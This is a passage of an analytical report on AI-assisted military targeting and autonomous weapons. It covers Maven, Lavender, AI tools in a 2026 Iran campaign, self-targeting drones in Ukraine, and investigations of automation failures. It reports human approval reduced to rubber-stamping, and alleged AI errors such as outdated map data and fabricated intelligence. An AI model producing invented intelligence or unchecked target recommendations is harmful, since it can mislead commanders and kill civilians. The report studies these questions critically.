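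Shabibi's "before" period therefore mixes about 15 months under the stricter rules with nine under the looser ones. It would be better to leave out the 15 months and compare March to December 2017 with the following two years, because similar rules applied in both periods. But that comparison would include fewer strikes, so chance would influence the result even more.

The counts are also uncertain. *US Forces in Somalia* gives Airwars' minimum for the whole American campaign since 2007 as 91 civilian deaths, counting only cases that the military confirmed or that Airwars considered fairly well reported. Yet the two minimums in the Somalia comparison total 104 for just four years, so Shabibi must have used a wider or revised set of reports. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria attributed some strikes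 by other forces to the United States, though its evidence comes from 2023. Broad criteria would not invalidate the comparison if the same share of reports were wrong in both periods, but nobody has shown that it was.

Official counts are less reliable. Africa Command once claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, while Amnesty International alleged 14 civilian deaths in just five of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. The military has since confirmed five civilian deaths for the whole campaign. Looser rules can also lower the official count of civilian deaths, because officials may classify more of the dead as combatants.

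Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the increase, and the data could not show that it did. The data also do not rule out that Maven prevented some harm, because looser rules alone might have led to even more deaths per strike. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 153 strikes used Maven. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. If operators in Somalia saw results like that, they may have ignored the software. These figures do not support the claim that AI makes targeting more precise, but they are also weak evidence against the newer system.

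### When the software is right and the strike is wrong

Accuracy figures for Maven usually measure whether the software detects an object, such as a vehicle, but a commander needs to know whether the people in the vehicle are enemies.

In 2019, American special forces were attacking the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria when the AI system Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, a farm worker named Barakat. He said he and his two friends were on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

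If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle close to the raid. The commander then had to judge the intentions of the people inside, probably in a hurry and possibly with his own soldiers in danger. If those inside had been fighters, the same detection might have saved American lives. With more sensitive detection, commanders must make this judgement about more objects. If they misjudge the same share as before, they will kill more civilians even though the software works as designed.

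The second case dates from February 2024, when the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped to identify targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. A spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

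A military that cannot tell which strikes used AI cannot work out whether those strikes kill more or fewer civilians, or properly investigate whether the software contributed to a death. In this case, the software may have identified the car correctly, and the failure would then be either not noticing a young man beside it or deciding that his death was acceptable.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel used AI at a larger scale in Gaza. Its army has a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and one called Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that Israeli analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system produced 100 a day in 2021. He said the army attacked about half of those 100.

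Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system gave most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one stage it had marked 37,000 people. Early in the war, officers hand-checked a sample of those marked and found that about 90% belonged to an armed group. The army then approved wide use of the list. One officer said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage", and called himself a "stamp of approval".

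A 10% error rate among the 37,000 people marked means that about 3,700 were marked wrongly. If the software scored all 2.3 million residents, that is only about one in 600 of those who did not belong to an armed group, a specificity of 99.8%. The error rate among those marked can still be 10% because most residents were civilians.

Even the 10% figure may be too low, because it depends on how the officers decided who was a member and on whether the sample resembled later lists. Abraham's sources also said that the software sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. Some officers reportedly checked only that the target was male, which would catch almost none of these errors.

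The Israeli army rejected much of this account. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition. The two sides may partly be describing different things, because a written requirement to examine each target does not show how long officers spent on it. The 20-second figure is one officer's account of his own work "at this stage", and others may have spent longer. Someone still had to locate the person and plan the attack, so the whole strike took more than 20 seconds.

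If 20-second checks were typical, the haste was hard to justify. Checking all 37,000 names would take about 206 working hours at that pace and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty officers working ten-hour days could finish the longer review in less than two weeks. If it caught half of the errors, it would remove about 1,850 people from the list. An officer compiling a list of suspected militants can usually take ten minutes over a name, unlike a missile-defence crew facing an attack. The army could reply that each fighter left alive for another week endangers its soldiers. That danger is real, but officers could review the most dangerous suspects first.

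The error rate also leaves out most of the possible harm. According to Abraham's sources, the army at times allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant, and often attacked these men at home. The army said it assesses proportionality separately for each attack. People set the limits the sources described, and under those limits even an error-free target list could lead to far more civilian than military deaths.

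### The 2026 war with Iran

Language models played a larger part in the American campaign against Iran. Lyngaas's sources said that Claude and other tools searched intelligence data and flagged possible targets for commanders. Airwars found that the first days of bombing hit far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign had. By 10 March, Iranian authorities had reported more than 1,200 dead.

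No public evidence shows how much of the pace of the strikes or the deaths was due to AI. Manson herself says the 1,000 targets of the first day need not have been "because of AI". The Pentagon's technology chief has said developing targets still relies mostly on human-led work. A force with enough aircraft, missiles and prepared target lists could probably have struck 1,000 targets in a day without language models.

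Two reported AI failures are equally uncertain. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter in which Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for investigations. They cited reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, the Iranian town where a missile destroyed a school. They also cited a report that the military had called off an operation to intercept a target because its intelligence may have contained something an AI had made up. The senators presented no independent proof of either failure. According to Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said there was no reason to believe AI was involved in targeting in Iran, but that she needed to know for certain. Her first statement is hard to reconcile with Central Command's public praise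 for its AI tools.

Officials say AI speeds up military work, but when a particular strike kills civilians, nobody can or will say whether AI was involved. The public therefore hears about the benefits but cannot measure the harm. Critics lack the same data, so they cannot infer that the software caused a particular mistake from the military's use of it elsewhere in the campaign.

### Calls for independent checks

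In September 2026, witnesses at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, warned that human approval may not be enough, Oliverio reports. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, among others. The experiments on machine advice support the warning, but no witness could draw on the military's records of how long reviewers take or how often they reject a target.

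A bill in Congress would require commanders, for five years, to verify every AI-generated target using a source that is not AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). It would exempt missile defence, where the delay caused by checking would do the most harm.

The bill's requirement is better than requiring approval alone because it asks for independent information. An analyst who approves a building as a target because software identified it as a barracks adds little, while a recent report from someone who has seen the building adds much more. However, it may be hard to tell which sources are free of AI. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produces AI-generated intelligence so routinely that it has created a standard label for it, and Whitworth said the agency wants to use AI "for everything, not just targeting". The bill also would not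 help if the second source shared the software's error. For example, an analyst could consult a human-made database containing the same outdated entry that misled the software.

Lawmakers have also tried to cover software that only advises. A House version of the annual defence bill would make the Pentagon set guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including the choice of targets and weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would fill the gap left by the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but they would not guarantee compliance. In the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, officials on four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ reports that only three of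 the ten posts in the office that teaches those principles were filled as of February.

### The case that better data prevents mistakes

The Pentagon's main defence is that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for any lawful use of AI. That establishes whom to blame, but an officer with three minutes and a list of coordinates may still be unable to find the mistake.

A stronger defence is that such software could prevent mistakes that people make without it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven day to day, had been an intelligence officer in wars where, according to Manson, the United States had enormous firepower but could not always direct it to the right place. He was frustrated that the military could not keep good records of roadside bombs, the main cause of American deaths in those wars. If one office knows that a building has become a clinic and another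 is planning to bomb it, a shared system could prevent the strike. It could also show a commander that children gather near a target every afternoon, so that he attacks at night or uses a smaller bomb.

This is plausible even if the machine has no better judgement than people. How much it would help depends on why wrongful strikes happen. If half of them happen because someone overlooked information the military already had, connecting the records could prevent up to half. If most happen because officers misread the intentions of people they can see, as may have happened to Barakat, more data of the same kind will prevent few. Combining the records also means that one outdated entry can mislead every unit that uses the shared system.

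Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures. If the company or the Pentagon has evidence that the software prevented mistaken strikes, publishing even a summary of it would support this claim better than another demonstration of the software's speed.

### What comparison would settle it

The public does not know which strikes used AI, how accurate the current models are in different terrain, how long people spend on each target, or how many of the AI's suggestions they reject. Several of these figures are secret, and the military may not have collected others. Civilian deaths are also becoming harder to count. Africa Command has stopped giving casualty estimates to reporters, though it says the pause is temporary.

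Researchers could answer much of the question by testing staff on past cases instead of in live strikes. They could take several hundred cases in which investigators later established what the target was, including mistaken strikes, and remove everything learned afterwards. Staff would then work through the cases with or without Maven, in random order and under the same time limit. The researchers would count how many lawful targets each group found, how many civilians each would have attacked, and how many of Maven's mistakes the staff caught. They would have to use cases that were not in Maven's training data.

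Such a test would not show how officers behave in a real campaign, so the military would also need better records of real strikes. For each strike, it would have to record whether AI suggested the target, whether a person had already found it, how long the review took and what independent source confirmed it. Commanders could roll out a new version of the software to units in random order, as the Saudi hospitals did with their sepsis alerts. Rules of engagement would have to stay the same throughout, or the results would have the same flaw as the Somalia comparison. Every American combatant command already uses Maven, so a clean comparison with units that have never had it may no longer be possible.

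By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 600 strikes with a tool and 600 without it to show reliably that it had reduced the share of strikes that harm civilians from 20% to 14%. The Somalia comparison covered 217 strikes, which is far too few. The more than 12,000 strikes in Iran would have been plenty if the military had recorded which ones used AI and had investigated the harm from each. Researchers would also have to report total deaths and what the strikes achieved, not only the harm per strike.

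## Weapons that pick and hit targets without approval of each strike

Officers who use Maven still approve each strike, even if nobody has checked the target properly. Some weapons fire without anyone approving each shot. Most of them protect ships, bases and cities from missiles and rockets. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with such defences in 2015. Drones that choose their own targets on the ground are newer and much rarer.

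### Seconds to stop a missile

A cruise missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second appears over a ship's horizon roughly 25 kilometres away and arrives about 80 seconds later. The ship's last defence is usually a rapid-firing gun with a range of one or two kilometres, so it has less than seven seconds to shoot. Nobody can identify the missile, ask for permission and give an order in that time.

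Crews therefore decide beforehand when a weapon may fire on its own. The American Phalanx gun, which has its own radar, fires only on a sailor's order in manual mode. In automatic mode, it detects an object, measures its speed and course, calculates whether it threatens the ship and opens fire, though a sailor can order it to stop. Larger American warships have Aegis, a system that controls missiles with a much longer range. Officers set rules in advance for the speed, height and course of objects that the ship may attack. In the most automatic setting, Aegis fires at anything that fits these rules unless someone stops it, so crews normally save that setting for a heavy attack.

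These crews supervise the weapon and can intervene, but they have little time to do so. Peter Burt of the campaign group Drone Wars UK warns in Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* that operators may be unable to monitor and override a system that automates too many functions. That is almost certainly true of a gun that must act within seven seconds.

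The crew controls the weapon mainly by choosing when to switch on its automatic mode, and having it off or on at the wrong time can do serious harm. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark had left its Phalanx on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. In 1991 the Phalanx on USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The gun fired at the cloud and hit the Missouri with several rounds.

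### Disputed interception rates

Armies usually report how well these defences work as an interception rate, which outsiders can rarely check. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that its Patriot system, which can also fire automatically, had stopped 80% of the Iraqi Scud missiles it engaged over Saudi Arabia and 50% over Israel. It later lowered the figures to 70% and 40%. In 1992 Congress's auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The Army lacked the data to judge most of the others, so the 9% is not a success rate. But Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage and found almost no evidence of any success. The estimates differ partly because an interceptor can damage a missile or knock it off course without destroying the warhead, which then lands somewhere else, and people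 disagree about whether that counts as a success.

Israel's Iron Dome has caused a similar dispute. During eight days of fighting in November 2012, the Israeli army counted 1,506 rockets from Gaza and 421 interceptions, and reported a success rate of 84%. That rate covers only the roughly 500 rockets Iron Dome fired at, because the system does not fire at rockets it calculates will land on open ground. It intercepted 28% of all 1,506 rockets.

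Postol judged from videos of the interceptors' smoke trails that the true success rate was at most 10%. Many interceptors seemed to approach from the side or from behind, where they would seldom destroy the warhead. Defenders of the system replied that such a low rate would have led to far more deaths and damaged buildings. This is a good point, but sirens and shelters also saved lives, and Israel has not published the data that could settle the matter. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report describes Iron Dome's operators as deciding almost instantly whether to fire, so even an agreed success rate would not show how well the system would do without them.

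An interception rate also doesn't show how often a system attacks something it shouldn't. Patriot missiles twice destroyed friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and both times they hit what they were aimed at.

### Drones that finish an attack after losing the signal

Pilots steer many of the drones that attack vehicles and troops in Ukraine by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone just before the drone arrives, so engineers have developed software known as target lock. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and the software then tracks it and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former pilot who now works as an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that humans are still significantly involved in every system now in the field, above all in choosing the target, according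 to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (2026).

A drone with target lock steers itself but does not choose what to attack, because a person has approved that particular strike. But the approval can become outdated. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link one kilometre from a truck, it takes 36 seconds to arrive. If a family car pulls up beside the truck in that time, nobody can call off the attack.

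The best-known figures for this guidance come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Bondar reports that the guidance raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that a unit can then often achieve its aim with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These claims are consistent, since a unit needs about eight drones on average for one success when each has a 12% chance, and fewer than two when each has a 75% chance.

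Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in a high figure. The two rates may also measure different things. Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a specific point on the target. If they hold piloted drones to a stricter standard, part of the gain comes from the looser definition of a hit. Pilots may also save guided drones for large targets in the open. A reliable comparison would require counting launches and hits against similar targets, with and without guidance.

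Ukraine bought 10,000 of these drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its new drones to have AI guidance in 2025, and calculates that this would increase their killing power twelvefold. But if the total number of drones stays the same and half of them become three to four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise to only 2 to 2.5 times the old figure.

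*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, is much more sceptical. It found that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI drones at scale. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said small front-line drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

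By contrast, CSIS reports that a module from the Ukrainian company ZIR can lock on from a kilometre away and hit vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour. Products differ, and companies usually describe their own at their best. Two articles support the sceptics. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* found that neither side had made target tracking work well enough for war, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

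However, these assessments are all dated, and the technology changes quickly. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned device became obsolete within three months. Pilots used drones with newer automatic features every day in 2025, according to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*. One model, the Bumblebee, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by that spring, according to its manufacturer. The guidance seems to work well enough for pilots to want it, but nobody has confirmed that it works 70–80% of the time.

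The 10–20% describes pilots who keep losing their signal, so the figures, even if right, do not show that software judges better than a pilot. Both armies also use drones connected to their pilots by fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. The Institute for the Study of War reports that they expanded the use of these drones when machine vision proved difficult. The cable limits the drone's range, but the pilot can see the target and change course until impact. Comparing software-guided drones with cabled ones would show how much the software adds besides resistance to jamming.

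### Drones that search for their own targets

A few drones receive only a route or an area and a set of things to attack. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian model that reportedly finds, classifies and selects targets, then strikes without an operator's authorisation. In 2025 tests, Russian forces launched 30 to 50 a day, in groups of two to six.

The best-documented deaths occurred in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian drone flew towards a petrol station, failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, according to *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* (2026), Tom's Hardware's summary of a New York Times investigation.

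Ukrainian officials had several reasons to think that software was choosing the target. The drone flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals, and it had no antenna through which a pilot could steer it. The missing antenna is weak evidence by itself, because a drone can fly to preset coordinates without one. But a drone doing that would not need an Nvidia computer of the kind investigators found, as Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* (2026) points out. Investigators said the computer's unencrypted memory held images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack, such as propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Nvidia confirmed the computer's model from photographs, but the description of the code is less certain because it comes from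 one side in the war.

The drone in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) chose only what to hit at a petrol station that its operators had selected, though the title uses the usual description, "fully autonomous". If the investigators are right, the drone was searching this civilian site for exactly what its developers had trained it to find. It then failed to fly around a building. It had not mistaken the three people it killed for soldiers.

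Ukraine has tested autonomous weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians, Antena 3 reports. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian developer, said that in an earlier trial near Bakhmut, drones lost contact with their operators, searched an area and attacked by themselves. According to InternetUA's summary of his account in New Scientist (2026), destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers lay there afterwards, and such drones are not in wide use. Outsiders cannot check either man's account. The evidence from Libya is weaker still. A report by UN experts, cited by Computer Weekly, suggests that a Turkish drone hunted fighters there by itself in 2020, but the experts did not establish that it killed anyone.

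### A hit is not the same as a correct choice

A hit rate measures how often a weapon strikes its target, but not who was there or whether anyone should have attacked. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, for example, would count as a miss. VTC News describes a Ukrainian pilot who locked a Bumblebee onto a warehouse after Russian drone operators had apparently moved in. Jamming had already defeated two ordinary drones, and the Bumblebee lost its link too, but it still struck the outer wall. That strike counts as a hit, although it is unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone, and it would still have counted as one if farmers had been sheltering inside.

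As with faster targeting, the effect of a higher hit rate on civilians depends on how many attacks commanders order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit sends 100 drones against 100 vehicles, five of which are civilian. At a hit rate of 15%, the drones hit 15 vehicles, on average fewer than one of them civilian. If guidance raises the rate to 75%, they hit 75, including about four civilian vehicles. But if the unit needs only 15 hits, it can send 20 guided drones, and five will miss instead of 85. On average, it then hits no more civilian vehicles than before, and far fewer warheads land in the wrong place.

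Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and spare anyone who is wounded or surrendering. Software that recognises types of object cannot meet these requirements by itself. CSIS reports that ZIR's software can identify objects including infantry, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. But soldiers also drive civilian cars, and a soldier who is surrendering still looks like infantry. This matters in practice because soldiers already surrender after seeing only drones. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who saw no Ukrainian soldiers until he gave himself up.

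Drones can also attack their own side, especially when both armies drive many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukrainian pilots plan missions with an application that helps them avoid friendly fire, while Russia still has to build a comparable system to train its drones to avoid friendly ones. If a drone has no communication link, operators cannot update it when a friendly unit moves after launch. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warns that a system error during a long autonomous flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians, so he expects operators to stay involved. Neither army has published how often its self-targeting drones make such mistakes.

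Some experts argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, Antena 3 reports, because a machine that checks what it will hit is safer than an artillery shell that cannot. They may well be right when the alternative is firing unguided shells into a town. But the benefit depends on what the software is trained to detect, and a drone trained only to find propane tanks will still strike them when a student is standing beside them.

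### An incoming missile and a person in a town

Automatic fire is much easier to justify against a missile over the sea than against a person in a town. Very few harmless things fly fast, low and straight towards a warship, while a fighter in a town may move just like a shopkeeper. A missile also has nobody on board who could be killed or surrender. The ship's crew cannot wait, but a drone crew looking for fighters in a town can often call off the attack, unless a fighter is about to shoot.

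As with emergency calls, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when real cases are rare. If a drone searches a district where 50 fighters live among 9,950 civilians, software that correctly identifies 90% of fighters and 99% of civilians would target 45 fighters and about 100 civilians. For nine out of ten of its targets to be fighters, it would have to correctly identify about 99.95% of civilians. War Room (2025), an online journal of the U.S. Army War College, describes a no man's land filling with drones "programmed to seek and destroy anything that moves", which would include any civilians moving there.

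Commanders can make the software's task easier by limiting where it searches. In June 2025 Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases and said they had hit 41 aircraft. Some drones lost their signal but continued along planned routes, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets, according to Dnes.bg's account of a Business Insider report (2026). Little else on a military airfield looks like a bomber, and few civilians are likely to be nearby, so even fairly simple software could choose correctly there. The operators who attacked Zaporizhzhia also sent their drone to one small place, but they chose a petrol station in a city.

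## What investigations of serious failures found

Interception and hit rates can show that a system fails, but investigations of single disasters are better at showing why. The four failures below happened in an ambulance service, on a warship, at missile batteries and in an air campaign. The important questions about each are what the machine did, what people did, how much time they had, and whether more or less autonomy would have helped.

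### London's ambulance dispatch system, 1992

Until October 1992, staff at the London Ambulance Service wrote each emergency call on a paper form. A conveyor belt took the form to a colleague, who looked for duplicates and passed it to the allocator for that part of the city. The allocator chose an ambulance, and a dispatcher contacted its crew. National standards allowed three minutes for the whole process. Managers hoped a new £1.5 million computer system would get an ambulance moving in under a minute in simple cases.

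South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes a plan in which software would propose the most suitable ambulance for most calls, and the person who answered the telephone would see the incident through. Only the most complex cases would go to a human allocator. As planned, this was a decision support system, but on 26 October, the first day of full operation, the software effectively chose the ambulances. The service used only the computer's allocations, and the control room no longer had paper records to check them against.

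The dispatch system could choose ambulances well only if it had near-perfect information about where each one was and whether it was free. It relied on automatic location equipment, whose accuracy some people doubted, and on crews pressing the right buttons in the right order. The radio network could not cope with the traffic. As the system's information became less accurate, it produced more warnings for staff to sort out by hand. Patients waited longer and callers rang again. The system often failed to recognise these calls as duplicates, which created more work and longer waits. Over 48 hours, some calls disappeared, more than one ambulance went to the same incident, and some ambulances took several hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*.

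The inquiry found that neither of the first two days had been exceptionally busy, although Health Secretary Virginia Bottomley had told Parliament two days after the launch that "exceptional circumstances" caused the breakdown (Hansard, 1992). Tech Monitor reported that the first day brought 600 more emergency calls than the usual 2,300 or so. Most of the increase came from duplicate calls and from people asking where their ambulance was, so the breakdown itself largely caused it.

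The inquiry also found that the computer worked as its designers intended on those two days, and that the design was at fault. On 4 November, a minor programming error crashed the system, and the backup, which nobody had tested adequately, did not take over. Staff went back to pen and paper.

Although staff had minutes to deal with each call, managers had more than a year to prepare. They were under pressure to improve poor response times, but created much of the rush themselves. When suppliers warned that the original deadline was too tight, the project team told them it was not negotiable.

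Less autonomy would almost certainly have helped. Other British services had first introduced computers for taking calls, and in some cases for mapping vehicles, and let them settle in before considering automatic proposals. If experienced allocators had still chosen the vehicles, the London service could have found the gaps in its location data without sending ambulances to the wrong places. But partial human control also did some damage, because some staff tried to keep their old, flexible ways of working within the new system and added to the confusion. The inquiry warned that regular second-guessing would impair such a system. It still recommended computerised dispatch, provided it was introduced in steps, had tested backups and had the confidence of the staff.

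People disagree about whether the failure caused any deaths. Union representatives said several patients had died because of it. The Independent reported that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown, and a case file from Middlesex University lists "loss of life" as the effect. The inquiry replied that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death, and asked the media to make this clear.

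Coroners' findings are a poor measure of deaths caused by delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 patients in cardiac arrest each waited ten minutes longer, and that each extra minute raised a patient's risk of dying by one percentage point on average. The delays would then have caused about two deaths. But most of the 20 patients would probably have died anyway, so a coroner examining any one case could not conclude that the delay caused the death. The inquiry's statement is therefore compatible with several deaths or none.

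### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military aircraft. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system can fire automatically in its highest setting, but the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

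Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings show the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. But sailors in the control room reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that the sailors also concluded the aircraft was flying at a fighter's speed and descending, possibly to attack. Shortly before the launch, the airliner was at about 12,000 feet and climbing, but the captain heard that it was below 8,000 feet and descending.

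Senior naval officers had feared that the inquiry would discredit Aegis, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Rear Admiral William Fogarty instead attributed the disaster mainly to the crew's mistakes under stress. The Secretary of Defense approved his findings, with some changes, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Fogarty thought the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The false F-14 report may have started this distortion. One operator had apparently left his identification equipment pointed at the airfield, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground.

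The displays made the mistake easier because they showed altitude as a plain number, so a sailor had to compare several readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Later researchers suggested that a reused track number was another cause. The system had changed the airliner's track number and then given the old one to a distant aircraft that was descending. A sailor who looked up the old number would have received accurate data on that aircraft instead of the airliner.

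Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers never received the "clear evidence" he thought he needed that the aircraft was not joining the battle, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Rogers was therefore waiting for proof that the aircraft was harmless, which an airliner's pilots could hardly provide if they did not know that anyone suspected them.

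The frigate USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, tracked the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. This allows a rare comparison of two crews in the same case, but the Sides was not in a gun battle, so stress rather than equipment may explain the difference.

Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. This is a good reason to trust the machine's measurements over the reports of frightened people, but not to let the machine fire by itself. Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude and speed but did not identify what it was. In automatic mode it would have applied whatever rule the officers had set. It would have shot down the airliner under a rule to fire at anything that came close, but not under a rule to fire only at aircraft descending towards the ship.

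Much simpler automation, such as an on-screen arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing, might have been enough. The Pentagon promised to change the displays and to test Aegis operators psychologically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, but it disciplined nobody.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

Fifteen years later, American missile crews made the opposite mistake by trusting a machine that was wrong. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing two British airmen and one American.

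On the night of 22 March 2003, the crew of a battery in Kuwait were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up a British Tornado returning to base. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and therefore a threat to the battery. The crew sent an electronic identification request, received no friendly reply and fired.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required, so a jet coming in to land could match them. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a headquarters' wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly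 and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had waited, the jet would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

In this case a human in the loop approved the shot, but had almost nothing to go on except the machine's own label. In the second case, on 2 April, another battery's software classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the battery was in automatic mode but its launchers were on standby, so it could not shoot. When an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", apparently only as a preparation, the crew unintentionally handed the decision to the machine, and it fired.

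In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. It found that the system worked largely automatically, a design that suits a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. False alarms matter more when real cases are that rare, as with emergency calls. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of their targets were friendly.

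The panel recommended involving the operators more. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews for many years, doubted that this alone would be enough. People are bad at watching an automatic system for hours while nothing happens, and a poorly trained crew will leave the decision to the machine whatever the rules say. Waiting longer would also have been dangerous if the Tornado had been a missile heading for the battery. Narrower criteria in the software and a working link to headquarters would probably have protected the Tornado better than another person pressing a button. The F/A-18 case is a clearer argument for less autonomy, because a crew in manual mode would have had to decide to shoot.

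### The school at Minab, 2026

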